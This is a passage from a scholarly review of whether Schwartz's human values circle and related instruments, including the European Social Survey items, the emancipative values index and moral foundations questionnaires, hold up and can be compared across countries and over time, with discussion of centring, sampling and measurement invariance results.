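| Openness to change and self-transcendence (growth); conservation and self-enhancement (protection) | Neighbours | −.72 to .08 | Less negative |
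| Openness to change and self-enhancement (person focus) | Neighbours | −.36 to .60 | Less positive, or negative |
| Conservation and self-transcendence (social focus) | Neighbours | −.45 to .55 | Less positive, or negative |

The opposite pairs correlated negatively in every sample, and their correlations did not depend on national income after the researchers accounted for schooling. Correlations between neighbouring values varied much more. In nearly all samples, people who put more weight on openness to change put less on self-transcendence, although the two are neighbours on the circle. This negative correlation was strongest in poorer countries. In richer countries, neighbouring values were more independent of each other, and the structure was closer to two separate dimensions. National income alone explained up to 40% of the differences between samples in the correlations between neighbours.

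One explanation is that people who struggle to meet their basic needs focus on protection, while people in richer societies can pursue more combinations of goals. Rudnev and colleagues describe an earlier study by Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt that sorted Europeans into five groups by their value priorities. Four groups, containing about 80% of the people, lay along the line from social focus to person focus. The fifth valued both openness to change and self-transcendence. It was most common in the more developed countries, and the researchers found no members in some of the less developed ones. A population without such people will have a flatter circle.

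This explanation is incomplete. At a given level of income, countries with more schooling had flatter structures, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that schools may teach pupils to think in terms of the individual against society, but warn that income and schooling are hard to separate statistically. Their analysis also compares countries with each other, so it doesn't establish that a country's value structure changes as it gets richer.

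The flattening might instead come from the way people answer questionnaires. Strack and Dobewall found that the contrast between growth and protection was weaker in samples where respondents tended more to give similar answers to everything, with a correlation of −.71. Rudnev and colleagues reply that three different questionnaires produced the same pattern, and that it is highly implausible for all three to share the same measurement fault. This is a good argument against blaming a few badly translated items, but it is less convincing against a habit that people bring to any rating scale. Careless answering alone does not explain the flattening, because random answers would not make conservation and self-transcendence rise and fall together, as they do in many poorer countries.

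These differences can affect the results of other research. Davidov and colleagues found that self-transcendence predicted favourable attitudes to immigrants more strongly in richer countries. Rudnev and colleagues think this may be because people in poorer countries who score high on self-transcendence also tend to score low on openness to change. If openness also makes people more favourable to immigrants, the two influences partly cancel out. Self-transcendence would then seem to have a weaker effect in poorer countries even if its effect were the same everywhere.

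### Does centring create the circle?

Most of these correlations come from centred scores, and centring makes some negative correlations unavoidable. Centring subtracts a person's average answer from each of their scores, so the scores must add up to zero. If one score is above zero, at least one other must be below it. When k scores have equal variance, the average correlation between them must be −1/(k − 1), which is −.33 for four scores and about −.06 for 19.

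Suppose that in the raw answers neighbouring higher-order values correlate at .5 and opposite ones at .2. People who rate one value highly tend to rate the others highly too, and no values conflict. After centring, which subtracts each person's average answer, neighbours correlate at −.11 and opposites at −.78. The arithmetic produces the strong negative correlation between opposites, but neighbours still have the higher correlation, as they did before. Centring doesn't create a circle when the raw correlations show none. If they had all been .4, they would all have become −.33. Centring can, however, change the order of the correlations if some values are more closely tied to a person's average answer than others.

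Bilsky and Janik found the circle even in maps drawn from raw, uncentred answers. When Rudnev and colleagues repeated their analysis without centring, almost all the correlations became positive, even those between opposite values, but their ranking stayed similar. The effect of national income on the neighbouring values also remained.

The order of the values doesn't depend on centring, but the evidence for conflict between them partly does. Response styles push every correlation up in the raw answers, and centring pushes them down, so we can't tell from either version whether a correlation is truly positive or negative. Surveys can show that people who value adventure are less likely to value safety than to value independence, but they can't easily show that these people care less about safety than others do.

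The problem is more serious for the ellipse. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz measured the opposition between growth and protection by correlating the average of five centred growth items with the average of seven centred protection items. The correlations ranged from about −.7 to −.4 across countries. But if the 21 items had no structure and every pair correlated equally, centring would still produce a correlation of about −.40 between the two averages. The weakest result is therefore what we would expect in a country without this opposition. Strack and Dobewall raised this concern, and it is one reason they estimated the size of each contrast from raw correlations, with a separate term for the tendency to answer every item alike.

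Another way around the problem is to look at individuals. The theory predicts that a person's scores should fall steadily in both directions around the circle from her most important value, and subtracting a constant from all her answers doesn't change that pattern. Rudnev and colleagues cite a study by Gollan and Witte in which the circle fit the answers of more than 70% of European respondents quite well, though less well in Southern and Eastern Europe. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz found that almost every individual's priorities followed the circle in British, American and Iranian samples. These results test the theory more directly, since it concerns goals that compete within one person's life.

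### Who has answered the questionnaires?

Schwartz acknowledged in 1994 that his test was limited to "contemporary literate cultures". Of his 97 samples, 83 were of schoolteachers or university students, and almost all came from major cities. Education and city life might themselves teach people to organise their values in a similar way. Fontaine and colleagues found that students fit the common structure better than teachers did, which gives some support to this possibility, although both groups are educated.

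Later studies cover a wider range of people, but unevenly. The European Social Survey has representative samples that include people with little schooling, but nearly all its countries are in Europe. Rudnev and colleagues reached many other countries through the World Values Survey, but they had only one item for each of the ten values and treat those results with caution. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's study, researchers recruited whoever was convenient. The average age was under 25 in 19 of the 49 groups, and 59% of all respondents were women. The only groups from sub-Saharan Africa were in Ghana and South Africa, and both answered in English. Steinmetz and colleagues analysed 318 tables, including eight from sub-Saharan Africa and six from southern Asia.

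Sample quality may also affect comparisons between rich and poor countries. If the respondents in a poor country are mostly students, they are probably better educated and better off than most people there. Their value structure may then be closer to a rich country's than the whole population's is, and the study would underestimate the effect of development. Differences in age or recruitment could also produce spurious differences between countries. The national samples in Europe avoid much of these problems, and the flattening appears in them too.

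Tests in rural populations are rare. Schwartz's early data include one of the few direct comparisons, between rural and urban teachers in Slovakia. The map for rural teachers needed three exchanges to reach the theoretical order, and the map for urban teachers needed 1.5. Each sample had fewer than 200 people, so chance could easily account for the difference. The rural teachers were also still literate professionals. None of these studies tested the circle in a small-scale society, such as a community of hunter-gatherers or isolated subsistence farmers. If small isolated groups have little use for universalism, as Schwartz's account implies, their circle might have a gap between benevolence and self-direction.

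## Can value scores be compared between countries and over time?

Researchers have to compare averages to say that Spaniards care more about security than Danes do, or that Europeans care more about equality than they did twenty years ago. For these comparisons, the intercepts matter as well as the loadings. Much of the testing has used the European Social Survey, which has included questions about values in every round since 2002. Through its eleventh round, the survey used the 21-item PVQ, which has three items for universalism and two for each of the other nine values.

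### Seven values instead of ten

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, analysed the answers of 39,596 people in the 20 countries of the first round. They first fitted the ten-value model in each country separately. Every item loaded at least .4 on its intended value, but in every country at least two pairs of values correlated so strongly that the model couldn't separate them. Merging these pairs left five to eight distinct values, depending on the country. Of the 61 merged pairs, 59 were neighbours on the circle. This fits the theory's account of which values are alike, but it also suggests that the questionnaire is too short to distinguish some of them.

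To test all 20 countries together, they merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, leaving seven values. They also had to let four items load on a second value. Two of these were the power items, which were less opposed to conformity and tradition than the merged power and achievement value was, probably because power is closer to those values on the circle than achievement is.

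The adjusted model had a CFI of .91, which didn't change when the researchers made the loadings equal across countries but dropped to .82 when they also made the intercepts equal. That drop of .09 is nine times the limit in Chen's rule. The RMSEA rose only from .01 to .02, which is within the rule's limit for that index, so a researcher who looked at the RMSEA alone would have accepted equal intercepts. Davidov and his co-authors relied on the CFI and several other measures that also got much worse. They concluded that researchers can compare how values relate to attitudes or age across the 20 countries, but can't rank all 20 by how much people care about the seven values.

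Maps of the same answers separate the ten values more clearly than factor analysis does. In 15 of the 20 countries, every value had its own region, and in each of the other five, only one pair of neighbouring values shared a region. Davidov and colleagues explain that mapping picks up the differences between items, while factor analysis relies on what the items for a value have in common. Two items per value provide little information about what they have in common.

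More items seem to help. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the items for a value agree, and normally runs from 0 to 1. According to Schwartz and Cieciuch, alpha for the ten values averages .57 in the 21-item version, .64 in the 40-item version and .76 in the 57-item version. In *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, Cieciuch and Davidov (2012) analysed answers to the 40-item version from 602 students in Germany and 602 in Poland. They found partial scalar invariance for nine of the ten values, all except stimulation. When they used only the 21 items closest to those in the European Social Survey, they found it for seven.

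Part of this advantage comes simply from having more items. Partial invariance requires two sound items per value, so a value with five items can have three faulty ones and still meet this requirement. The researchers also had to drop two items from the longer version. One of them, about equal treatment, expressed benevolence more than universalism in both countries.

### Comparing two countries at a time

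Value scores that fail a comparability test across 20 countries may still pass it for two of them. Davidov and colleagues tested Denmark and Spain. Once they let five of the 21 intercepts differ between the countries, the model fit well enough to compare all seven values. Spaniards scored higher on security (by 0.91 on the six-point scale), power and achievement (0.42), universalism and benevolence (0.12), and conformity and tradition (0.10). Danes scored higher on hedonism (0.40) and self-direction (0.11), and the two countries did not differ on stimulation.

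Some of these results are more reliable than others. Two of the five intercepts that differed belong to the four items for conformity and tradition. If those two items shifted together, the data can't show which pair is biased, those two or the other two. The difference in conformity and tradition is only 0.10, so using the two shifted items as the standard instead could change its size or even its direction. The difference in security is much larger, but it depends on only two items, and a bias that affected both equally would have gone unnoticed.

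The same method allowed comparisons of all seven values between Denmark and Belgium, but only five between Belgium and Spain. The two values it ruled out were stimulation and hedonism, on which Denmark can still be compared with each of the other two countries. This can happen because different survey items may be at fault in each pair of countries. Researchers therefore can't rank many countries by combining pairwise comparisons.

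Some of the differences between countries may come from how people took the survey. In the first round, 86% of respondents answered the values questions with an interviewer present, but nearly everyone in Finland and Sweden, and half the sample in Norway, filled them in alone and returned them by post. Experiments have found that scalar invariance can fail between interviews and self-completed forms, so a gap between Sweden and Spain could partly reflect the interviewer's presence.

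### Nineteen values in 49 groups

The 57-item PVQ provides more items for testing invariance. Schwartz and Cieciuch ran the test on the same 49 cultural groups whose values they had mapped. They fitted a separate model for each higher-order value because items can also relate to values on the opposite side of the circle, which would complicate a single model. The table shows the CFI at each step.

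| Higher-order value | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .953 | .947 | .877 |
| Openness to change | .941 | .930 | .823 |
| Conservation | .940 | .933 | .865 |
| Self-enhancement | .941 | .923 | .803 |
| Self-enhancement, adjusted | .963 | .942 | .820 |

For conservation, the configural model has a CFI of .940, above the minimum of .90. Making the loadings equal in all 49 groups lowers the CFI by .007, within Chen's limit of .01, so the metric step passes. Making the intercepts equal lowers it by a further .068, so the scalar step clearly fails. Self-transcendence follows the same pattern. Openness to change is borderline at the metric step, where its CFI falls by .011. Its RMSEA hardly changes, though, and Schwartz and Cieciuch count it as a pass.

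The self-enhancement model has an acceptable CFI at the configural step, but its RMSEA is .088, above the limit of .08. When the researchers fitted the model to each group separately, only 22 of the 49 met that limit. Some of the items are too similar. For instance, the items about having ambitions and being successful are closer to each other than to the third achievement item, about having one's achievements recognised. The adjusted model allows for two such overlaps, and its configural fit is acceptable. But its CFI still falls by .021 at the metric step, twice the limit, so Schwartz and Cieciuch are generous in describing it as close to metric invariance.

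The self-enhancement model fit worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs. Across the 49 groups, its fit, measured by CFI, correlated at .55 with the Human Development Index, a measure of countries' income, education and life expectancy. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people who face scarcity distinguish less between kinds of self-interest, such as wealth, influence and success. This is plausible, but the samples also differed in age, recruitment and language.

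Schwartz and Cieciuch say that metric invariance lets researchers compare how values correlate with other variables and how populations rank them. The measurement model supports the claim about correlations but not the one about rankings, because rankings also depend on the intercepts, which can differ between populations under metric invariance.

### Approximate tests accept more countries

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) compared exact and Bayesian tests on universalism, the one value with three items in the European Social Survey. The data came from 173,071 respondents in the 15 countries that took part in all six rounds from 2002 to 2012, which made 90 country-rounds (one country's sample in one round).

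In the exact test, metric invariance held across all 90 country-rounds. To compare averages, the researchers required only partial scalar invariance, which let one of the three intercepts differ, but they still had to drop 53 country-rounds, leaving 37. Denmark and Switzerland dropped out completely because two items, one about trying to understand people who are different and one about caring for nature, worked differently there in every round.

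The Bayesian test allowed comparisons among 73 country-rounds. The researchers set the variance at 0.05, which tolerates differences of up to about 0.44, and freed the intercepts that differed more. Even then, the model only just fit. Its posterior predictive p-value was .052, on a scale where about .50 means the model reproduces the data well and close to zero means it doesn't. The number of comparable samples roughly doubled because the standard was looser, not because of new evidence about how people understood the items.

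The choice of method also changed the apparent results. In Poland, simple averages of the raw answers suggested that people cared considerably more about universalism in 2012 than in 2002, but the Bayesian model showed no difference. In Ireland, the raw averages did not change, but the Bayesian model showed a slight increase. Across the 73 country-rounds, the raw averages correlated at .997 with the exact model's averages but at only .85 with the Bayesian model's.

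Zercher and colleagues conclude that the raw and exact averages are biased, because only the Bayesian model fit the data acceptably for all 73. The Bayesian model is the best supported of the three, but it barely fit, and a model that fits can still be wrong about the averages. It seems safer to conclude that the survey doesn't settle whether universalism rose in Poland.

Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, applied the Bayesian method to all four higher-order values in 15 countries over the same six rounds. Openness to change and self-enhancement were approximately invariant in almost all rounds, while self-transcendence and conservation were approximately invariant in only some of the countries. In the study of 49 groups, invariance had been weakest for self-enhancement and strongest for self-transcendence. The two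 studies used different questionnaires, tests and populations, and it isn't clear which difference explains the reversal. The reversal suggests that researchers can't simply label some values as comparable and others as not.

### Comparing a country with its own past

Comparing a country's scores over time should be easier than comparing countries, since the language and usually the translation stay the same. In an early study, *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, Davidov (2008) found both metric and scalar invariance between the first and second rounds in each of 19 countries, so researchers could compare each country's average values in 2002–3 with those in 2004–5.

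*Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* covers all 11 rounds that used the old questionnaire, from 2002 to 2024, with 261 samples and 374,565 people. The theoretical model of values fit the data as a whole. When the researchers pooled each country's rounds, both the relations between values and the pattern of average values could be compared across countries. When they tested each country's sample in each round separately, they found signs that results from single samples may not be comparable. The pooled data may look better because combining many rounds evens out the peculiarities of single samples.

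Of the 35 countries that had taken part more than once, only 17 showed metric invariance over time. In the other 18, researchers can't assume that the items were equally good indicators of the values they were meant to measure in every round. If security predicted opposition to immigration more strongly in 2024 than in 2002 in one of these countries, the link might have become stronger, or the survey might have become better at measuring security.

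This result differs from Davidov's partly because the test is stricter. His test required only two neighbouring rounds to agree, whereas this one requires all 11 to agree for a country that took part in every round, and small shifts can add up over 22 years. But the stricter test doesn't explain the study's other finding, that the model tended to fit less well over time and the basic value structure changed.

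The causes could lie in the respondents or in the survey. A portrait of someone who looks after the environment may have made respondents think of tidy woods in 2002 and climate policy in 2024. Migration and ageing change who lives in a country, and survey agencies may change how they recruit and interview people. Researchers can't tell from an invariance test which of these explanations is right. Davidov and colleagues had warned that their results applied only to the countries and data they had tested, and had advised researchers to repeat the analysis in later studies.

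In *Human Values*, Casanova used the survey to study 13 European Union countries between 2002 and 2018, and reports a change at the top of the value hierarchy, where solidarity with friends, equality and freedom had stood out at first. Interpreting this as a change in what people care about requires assuming that the intercepts stayed the same for 16 years, which is a bold assumption for any country where even the loadings may have changed. Casanova also found that socially excluded people were more likely to leave the values questions unanswered, so a change in who answers could affect the averages too.

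### A new questionnaire from 2025

The twelfth round, in 2025–26, replaced the questionnaire. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the new 20-item version. The survey was moving from home interviews to forms that respondents complete themselves, online or on paper, and the old portraits were long for such forms. They also came in separate versions for men and women, which would have added pages to a paper form and left out people who are neither. Most of the new items are a single sentence about what is important to "this person". This also addresses an old criticism that many of the two-sentence portraits covered two things at once.

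The European Social Survey (2026) notes in its questionnaire for Switzerland that the wording of every item has changed. Some of the content has also changed.

| Value | Old portrait | New portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Has new ideas, is creative and does things in an original way | Develops their own opinions |
| Conformity | Thinks people should do as they're told and always follow rules, even when nobody is watching | Never violates rules or regulations |
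| Hedonism | Looks for every chance to have fun and does things that give pleasure | Enjoys life's pleasures |
| Humility | Is humble and modest and avoids attention | Is humble |

Someone with firm opinions and no interest in being creative would probably score higher on self-direction with the new items than with the old ones. Sommer and her co-authors say that researchers can't directly compare old and new scores. They expect the relative importance of the values to remain largely stable within and across countries, but say nobody can verify this until the data are available. Hanson, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Questionnaire design of the revised Human Values Scale for cross-cultural surveys*, likewise advise caution and plan a note for users that matches old items to new ones.

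If a country's average for hedonism rises from 4.0 in the eleventh round to 4.3 in the twelfth, people may have come to care more about pleasure, the new sentence may be easier to agree with, or respondents may be franker when no interviewer is listening. The two averages don't show how much each of these contributed, and neither does a note that matches the old items to the new ones. Researchers could estimate the effect of the wording by giving the old version to a random part of the sample in the same year, and the effect of the interviewer by also randomly assigning the method of answering. They would need to do this in each language, because a new translation may raise scores in one country and lower them in another.

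The survey's designers have tried to avoid creating new problems for comparisons between countries. They had the items translated into five languages before settling the wording, so that they could fix sentences that were hard to translate. They also tested the whole questionnaire in Bulgaria and Ireland and found no major problems. Some differences between languages cannot be removed. Many languages have no gender-neutral equivalent of "they". In French, for example, the translation can end up with "elle" (she) because the word for "person" is feminine. Comparisons should also improve if all countries now use self-completion, because countries like Sweden and Spain will no longer use different methods.

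It will be harder to check whether they have improved. The 20 items cover all 19 values, with two items for achievement and one for each of the others. Sommer and colleagues write that researchers can test for measurement invariance once the data are available, but such a test needs several items per value. Researchers can still test the four higher-order values and some of the original ten, such as universalism, which has three items. They can't test stimulation or hedonism this way, because each has only one.

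### Do individuals keep their priorities?

The European Social Survey interviews different people in each round, so even a perfect questionnaire would show only how a population has changed, not how individuals have. If half the people in a country raise their security score from 3 to 5 and the other half lower theirs from 5 to 3, the national average stays at 4 although everyone has changed. The average can also fall without anyone changing, as older people who value security highly die and younger people who care less about it become old enough to be surveyed.

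According to the theory, a person's values should be fairly stable. Schwartz and Cieciuch write that one defining feature of values is that they have a "relatively enduring" order of importance. To test this, researchers need to survey the same people repeatedly (a panel study) and correlate their scores from different years.

Short questionnaires make people's values look less stable than they are. If random errors in the two years are unrelated, the observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the measure's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that isn't error. The old 21-item version has an average alpha of .57. If we use that as an estimate of reliability, people whose priorities hadn't changed at all would show a correlation of only about .57. With the 57-item version, scored as ten values, it would be about .76. If a two-item score has a reliability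 of .57, the standard formula gives about .40 for a single item of the same quality. A low correlation in a panel that uses the 20-item version could therefore come from measurement error alone, unless researchers correct for it.

The German Socio-Economic Panel, which has followed households since 1984, added the new items in 2025, including for its refugee sample. One round can't show change, but the interviews researchers held beforehand to test the questions give some idea of what to look for. Six of the 21 people they interviewed were refugees from Ukraine. Several participants said they had become different people since the war began and they had to leave home, and asked whether to answer as they were before or as they were now, particularly about security, pleasure and independence. The researchers added the word "now" to the instructions, and the European Social Survey uses the same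 wording.

Hanson and colleagues think this suggests that values may change after major shocks to a society. The evidence comes from a handful of people looking back on their own lives, and some of their comments could be explained without a change in values. One participant said that traditions didn't matter at the moment because they were living in a foreign culture. That person may care less about tradition than before, or may care just as much but have little opportunity to act on it. Another comment was that it was unclear which state the item about a strong state referred to. Someone who thought of Ukraine before the move and of Germany after it could give a different answer without caring any more or less about security.

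## Do other ways of mapping values travel better?

Most of the evidence for the value circle comes from Schwartz's questionnaires, so the circle's strengths and weaknesses could come from the questionnaires rather than from values in general. Studies that used other methods can help check this. Some researchers have mapped countries by their people's views on religion, family and politics. Others have asked people what makes an act right or wrong, or asked them to name their goals in their own words.

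### A map of countries

The World Values Survey has collected national samples' views on religion, politics and family life since the early 1980s. Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, whose materialist and postmaterialist types Schwartz criticised, used these data for a well-known map of the world's cultures. They average each country's answers on ten indicators, then use factor analysis to look for a few dimensions that account for most of the differences between these averages. Two dimensions account for more than 70% of the differences.

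The World Values Survey maps societies on two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, with indicators such as the importance of God and national pride. The other runs from survival to self-expression values, with indicators such as trust in other people and acceptance of homosexuality. According to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the first dimension reflects how much religious doctrine matters in a society, and the second reflects how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. The German science news service idw reports that the 2023 map covers 111 countries and societies. Their relative positions have hardly changed since the early 1980s, although populations that grow richer and better educated tend to become more secular and self-expressive.

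Schwartz's map plots values, positioned by how they correlate among people within a population, whereas this map plots countries. Suppose people in country A average 3 out of 10 on both trust and tolerance, people in country B average 7 on both, and within each country trusting people are no more tolerant than suspicious ones. With many such countries, trust and tolerance would form a single dimension on the map, even though they would be uncorrelated among people in any one country.

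Country averages can also share an error, such as a national habit of choosing extreme answers, and interviewing more people doesn't remove it. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, points out that if such an error affects several questions, their country averages will seem more closely related than they are.

### The emancipative values index

Welzel developed the self-expression dimension into an index of emancipative values. It is meant to measure how strongly people claim authority over their own lives and how far they grant the same authority to everyone else. The index has four components with three items each, and a country's score is a simple average.

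| Component | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Wanting children to learn independence and imagination, and not choosing obedience |
| Choice | Finding divorce, abortion and homosexuality acceptable |
| Equality | Rejecting the ideas that education matters more for boys, that men should come first when jobs are scarce, and that men make better political leaders |
| Voice | Giving priority to free speech, more say in government, and more say at work and in the community |

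If the four components express one underlying desire for freedom, they should correlate in every population. Sokolov describes an early test by Alemán and Woods (2016), who used data from 1981 to 2014 to examine both the map's original dimensions and Welzel's newer ones. Their software found no solution for all 98 countries at once, so they compared cultural zones, groups of countries that Welzel defined partly by shared history. They concluded that the measures were mostly not comparable, except among "a small number of Western post-industrial societies". For emancipative values, however, they used two components instead of four and tested only four of Welzel's ten zones, three of which were each represented by a single country.

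Sokolov tested the full index in all ten zones, using data from the survey's sixth round (2010 to 2014). In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was below .30, negative or indistinguishable from zero. He had to drop the scarce jobs item in three zones and the free speech item in five before the model would run. The index therefore failed at the configural step. The three zones with the world's most developed countries also differed from one another in which items belonged together.

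Part of the problem is the format of the questions. Respondents pick qualities for children from a list and rank goals for their country, so choosing one item leaves less room for the others. This lowers the correlations between items for purely arithmetical reasons, much as centring does. But "equality", which uses ordinary agree-or-disagree questions, also failed.

Only "choice" had high loadings in every zone. For the exact test across the ten zones, the supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* reports a CFI of 1.000 for the configural model, .911 with equal loadings and .557 with equal intercepts. The configural model's perfect fit is uninformative, because a model with one latent variable and three items has enough free parameters to reproduce almost any set of correlations. The drops of .089 and .354 far exceed Chen's limit of .01.

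Sokolov then used the Bayesian test, which tolerates small differences. With a variance of 0.01, "choice" passed across the ten zones when he used the divorce item as the anchor, but failed when he used homosexuality. With a variance of 0.05, it passed whichever item he used. He also compared countries within each of the survey's six rounds, with a variance of 0.05. Four of the rounds passed without adjustment. Round six passed once he let the homosexuality item vary, and round four passed only after he removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

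In most of the countries that fit badly, all of them with Muslim majorities, people's views on homosexuality poorly predicted their views on abortion and divorce. Sokolov attributes this to religion, since Islamic law forbids homosexual acts but permits abortion and divorce in some circumstances. If this is right, the poor fit reflects a real difference in how people group moral questions, and a better translation would not remove it.

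The index may also combine values that correlate positively only in some parts of the world. "Autonomy" resembles openness to change in Schwartz's theory, and "equality" resembles the universalism in self-transcendence. *Human Values and Modernization*, which applies parts of Inglehart and Welzel's method to Schwartz's data, reports a positive correlation between openness to change and self-transcendence in Europe and its former settler colonies, but a strong negative one in Asia and Africa. An index that adds the two together would make more sense in the first group than in the second. This difference can't fully explain the index's failure, because the index also failed among Western zones.

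Rudnev recalls in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that when he and Hermann Dülmer tried to test self-expression values across countries, their models did not converge either. He also describes a 2012 dispute in which Bomhoff and Gu argued that the self-expression index was inconsistent in East Asia. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), Welzel and Inglehart reject this whole line of criticism and propose judging an index mainly by how well it relates to other variables.

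Questions about concrete issues may be especially hard to compare, because people answer them with their own country's circumstances in mind. In *Context Matters*, Lomazzi, Reinl and Seddig (2026) examined why the European Values Study's questions about solidarity had earlier reached only metric invariance. Two items, about concern for immigrants and for Europeans, caused most of the problem. Across 21 European Union countries, the researchers could statistically explain the uneven answers by differences in immigration, in how close people felt to Europe and in broader cultural values. "Immigrant" may suggest a refugee in one country and a foreign worker in another. The item about scarce jobs in the emancipative values index could have the same weakness, since scarcity is a daily worry in some countries and hypothetical in others.

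### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory describes the concerns behind people's judgments of right and wrong. Its original version has five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. These overlap with Schwartz's values of benevolence, universalism, conformity and tradition. But they aren't values in his sense, since someone can think disloyalty is wrong without making loyalty a guiding goal. The theory treats the foundations as products of evolution, which gives a strong reason to expect them in every culture.

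Graham and colleagues published the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2011. Respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are to their moral judgments and how much they agree with certain statements. The original respondents had found the survey's website themselves because they wanted to explore their morals, and nearly 95% of them came from Western industrialised democracies.

The results were much weaker when researchers gave a 20-item version to students in 27 countries on five continents. They divided the countries into three sets of nine so they could revise the model on one set and check it on the next. In all nine countries of the first set, the five-foundation model estimated at least one correlation between foundations at more than 1. Correlations can't exceed 1, so this suggests that five foundations were too many for these answers. When they pooled the data from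 these countries, only half of the items loaded most strongly on the foundation they were supposed to measure.

They then built a looser model from the pooled answers. It ran in six countries in the second set but only two in the third. Even across those six, the CFI was .870 at the configural step, below the usual minimum of .90. It fell to .819 with equal loadings and .621 with equal intercepts.

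The researchers suggest several explanations unrelated to culture. The short version has only four items per foundation, the items always came in the same order, and most national samples had 200 to 400 people. But a questionnaire about general beliefs, the Social Axioms Survey, did much better with the same respondents. An international team had developed it from the start, whereas the moral foundations items came from a Western setting and were translated later.

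*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* reaches a more favourable conclusion. The study used the short questionnaire in 30 societies and found the five foundations in both WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD societies. The loadings differed, so the model showed configural but not metric invariance. Comparing two large blocs is also an easier test than comparing many separate countries, because differences among the countries within a bloc can average out.

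Problems also appear within the West. Harper and Rhodes (2021) could not reproduce the five foundations in the United Kingdom, and suggested two broader factors, compassion and traditionalism, might describe the answers better. In the United States, Davis and colleagues (2016) compared Black and White students one foundation at a time and found metric but not scalar invariance. A national sample can therefore hide the kind of differences researchers look for between nations.

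Mohammad Atari and colleagues set out to build a better instrument. *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes the project as an attempt to get beyond WEIRD morality. They split fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match people's contributions). They wrote 116 new items and narrowed them down using samples from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then tested 50 of them on 3,902 people in 19 other countries and kept 36, six for each foundation.

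The six-foundation model had a CFI of .896 and an RMSEA of .052 across the 19 countries. The team calls this strong evidence of configural invariance, although the CFI is just short of .90. They used the alignment method to compare the averages. The table shows the share of intercepts that differed; the usual limit is 25%.

| Foundation | Intercepts that differed between countries |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% |
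| Proportionality | 11.4% |
| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 24.6% |
| Purity | 39.5% |

The loadings hardly differed, and five of the six foundations passed. Purity failed, and the item that caused the most trouble compares the human body to a temple. This is a clear improvement on the first questionnaire, but the test was also less able to detect real differences, because each country had only about 200 respondents, half the minimum that Luong suggests for a group. Kara-Yakoubian also relays the researchers' warning that they reached only people educated enough to complete an online survey. Less educated people might have understood the items differently.

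The structure of the new moral foundations questionnaire also varies across countries. Equality and proportionality correlated at .21 on average, ranging from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. They tended to be more independent in WEIRD societies, but the evidence for this is weak because the standard error was nearly as large as the effect. Rudnev and colleagues similarly found that neighbouring values on the Schwartz circle were more independent in richer countries.

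### Starting from people's own words

Researchers choose the questions in each of these questionnaires. If they leave out an important goal, an invariance test won't reveal the omission. Psychologists can reduce this risk by asking people in one culture about their goals before comparing the answers with a general theory.

Tevrüz, Turgut and Çinko (2015), in *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values*, did this in Turkey. In earlier studies, the research group had asked 239 students and working people why people work, and 142 students and parents what it means to be successful. They condensed the answers into 23 portraits like those in the PVQ. Then they added one portrait for each of Schwartz's ten values and gave all 33 to 593 students at six universities in Istanbul.

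On the resulting map, the ten Schwartz portraits appeared in the theoretical order, and the local portraits fell into the same four regions. Gaining money and status fell in the self-enhancement region, fulfilling religious duties in conservation, and contributing to society in self-transcendence. The program started from a neutral arrangement, whereas Bilsky and Janik started from the theoretical positions, so this method favored the circle less.

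The details fit less well. Four goals (setting up a family, children's welfare, family wellbeing and an orderly life) formed their own cluster within conservation. The openness region contained an extra group of goals that did not fit Schwartz's idea of independent thought. No local portrait lay close to universalism. This could mean that universalism matters less to Turkish students, but the original questions were about work and success, and few people would mention tolerance or world peace in reply.

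Tevrüz and colleagues also conclude that openness to change and conservation did not conflict as the theory predicts, because the students gave them similar priority. This doesn't follow, because the circle is based on how values correlate, not on their average importance. The two regions still lay apart on the Turkish map.

Lexical studies collect the words that a language offers for describing people or their goals, on the assumption that people coin words for what matters to them. The approach is best known from research on personality traits, where it has uncovered dimensions that imported questionnaires miss. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) describes a South African inventory based on how people talk about personality in the country's 11 official languages. Four of its six dimensions closely match standard Western ones,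 while the other two concern how people treat each other, such as whether they seek harmony or find fault.

A Chinese inventory that combines local and imported concepts also has a dimension for reciprocity, avoiding open conflict and saving face. Both inventories measure traits rather than values, so neither tests the Schwartz circle. But they show that a list drawn up elsewhere can leave out concepts such as face, which was missing from Schwartz's original ten values.

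### The instruments side by side

The next table compares the main questionnaires by the strictest level each reached. The "looser" results come from the Bayesian and alignment methods.

| Questionnaire | Populations in the exact test | Exact result | Looser result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, 57 items | 49 cultural groups | Metric for three of the four higher-order values | Not reported for these groups |
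| Schwartz, 21 items | 20 countries | Metric, after merging ten values into seven | Universalism comparable in 73 of 90 country-rounds |
| Emancipative values index | 10 cultural zones | Not configural | "Choice" comparable, with exceptions |
| Moral foundations, 20 items | 27 countries | No common five-foundation model | None |
| Moral foundations, 36 items | 19 countries | Configural, narrowly | Five of six foundations comparable |

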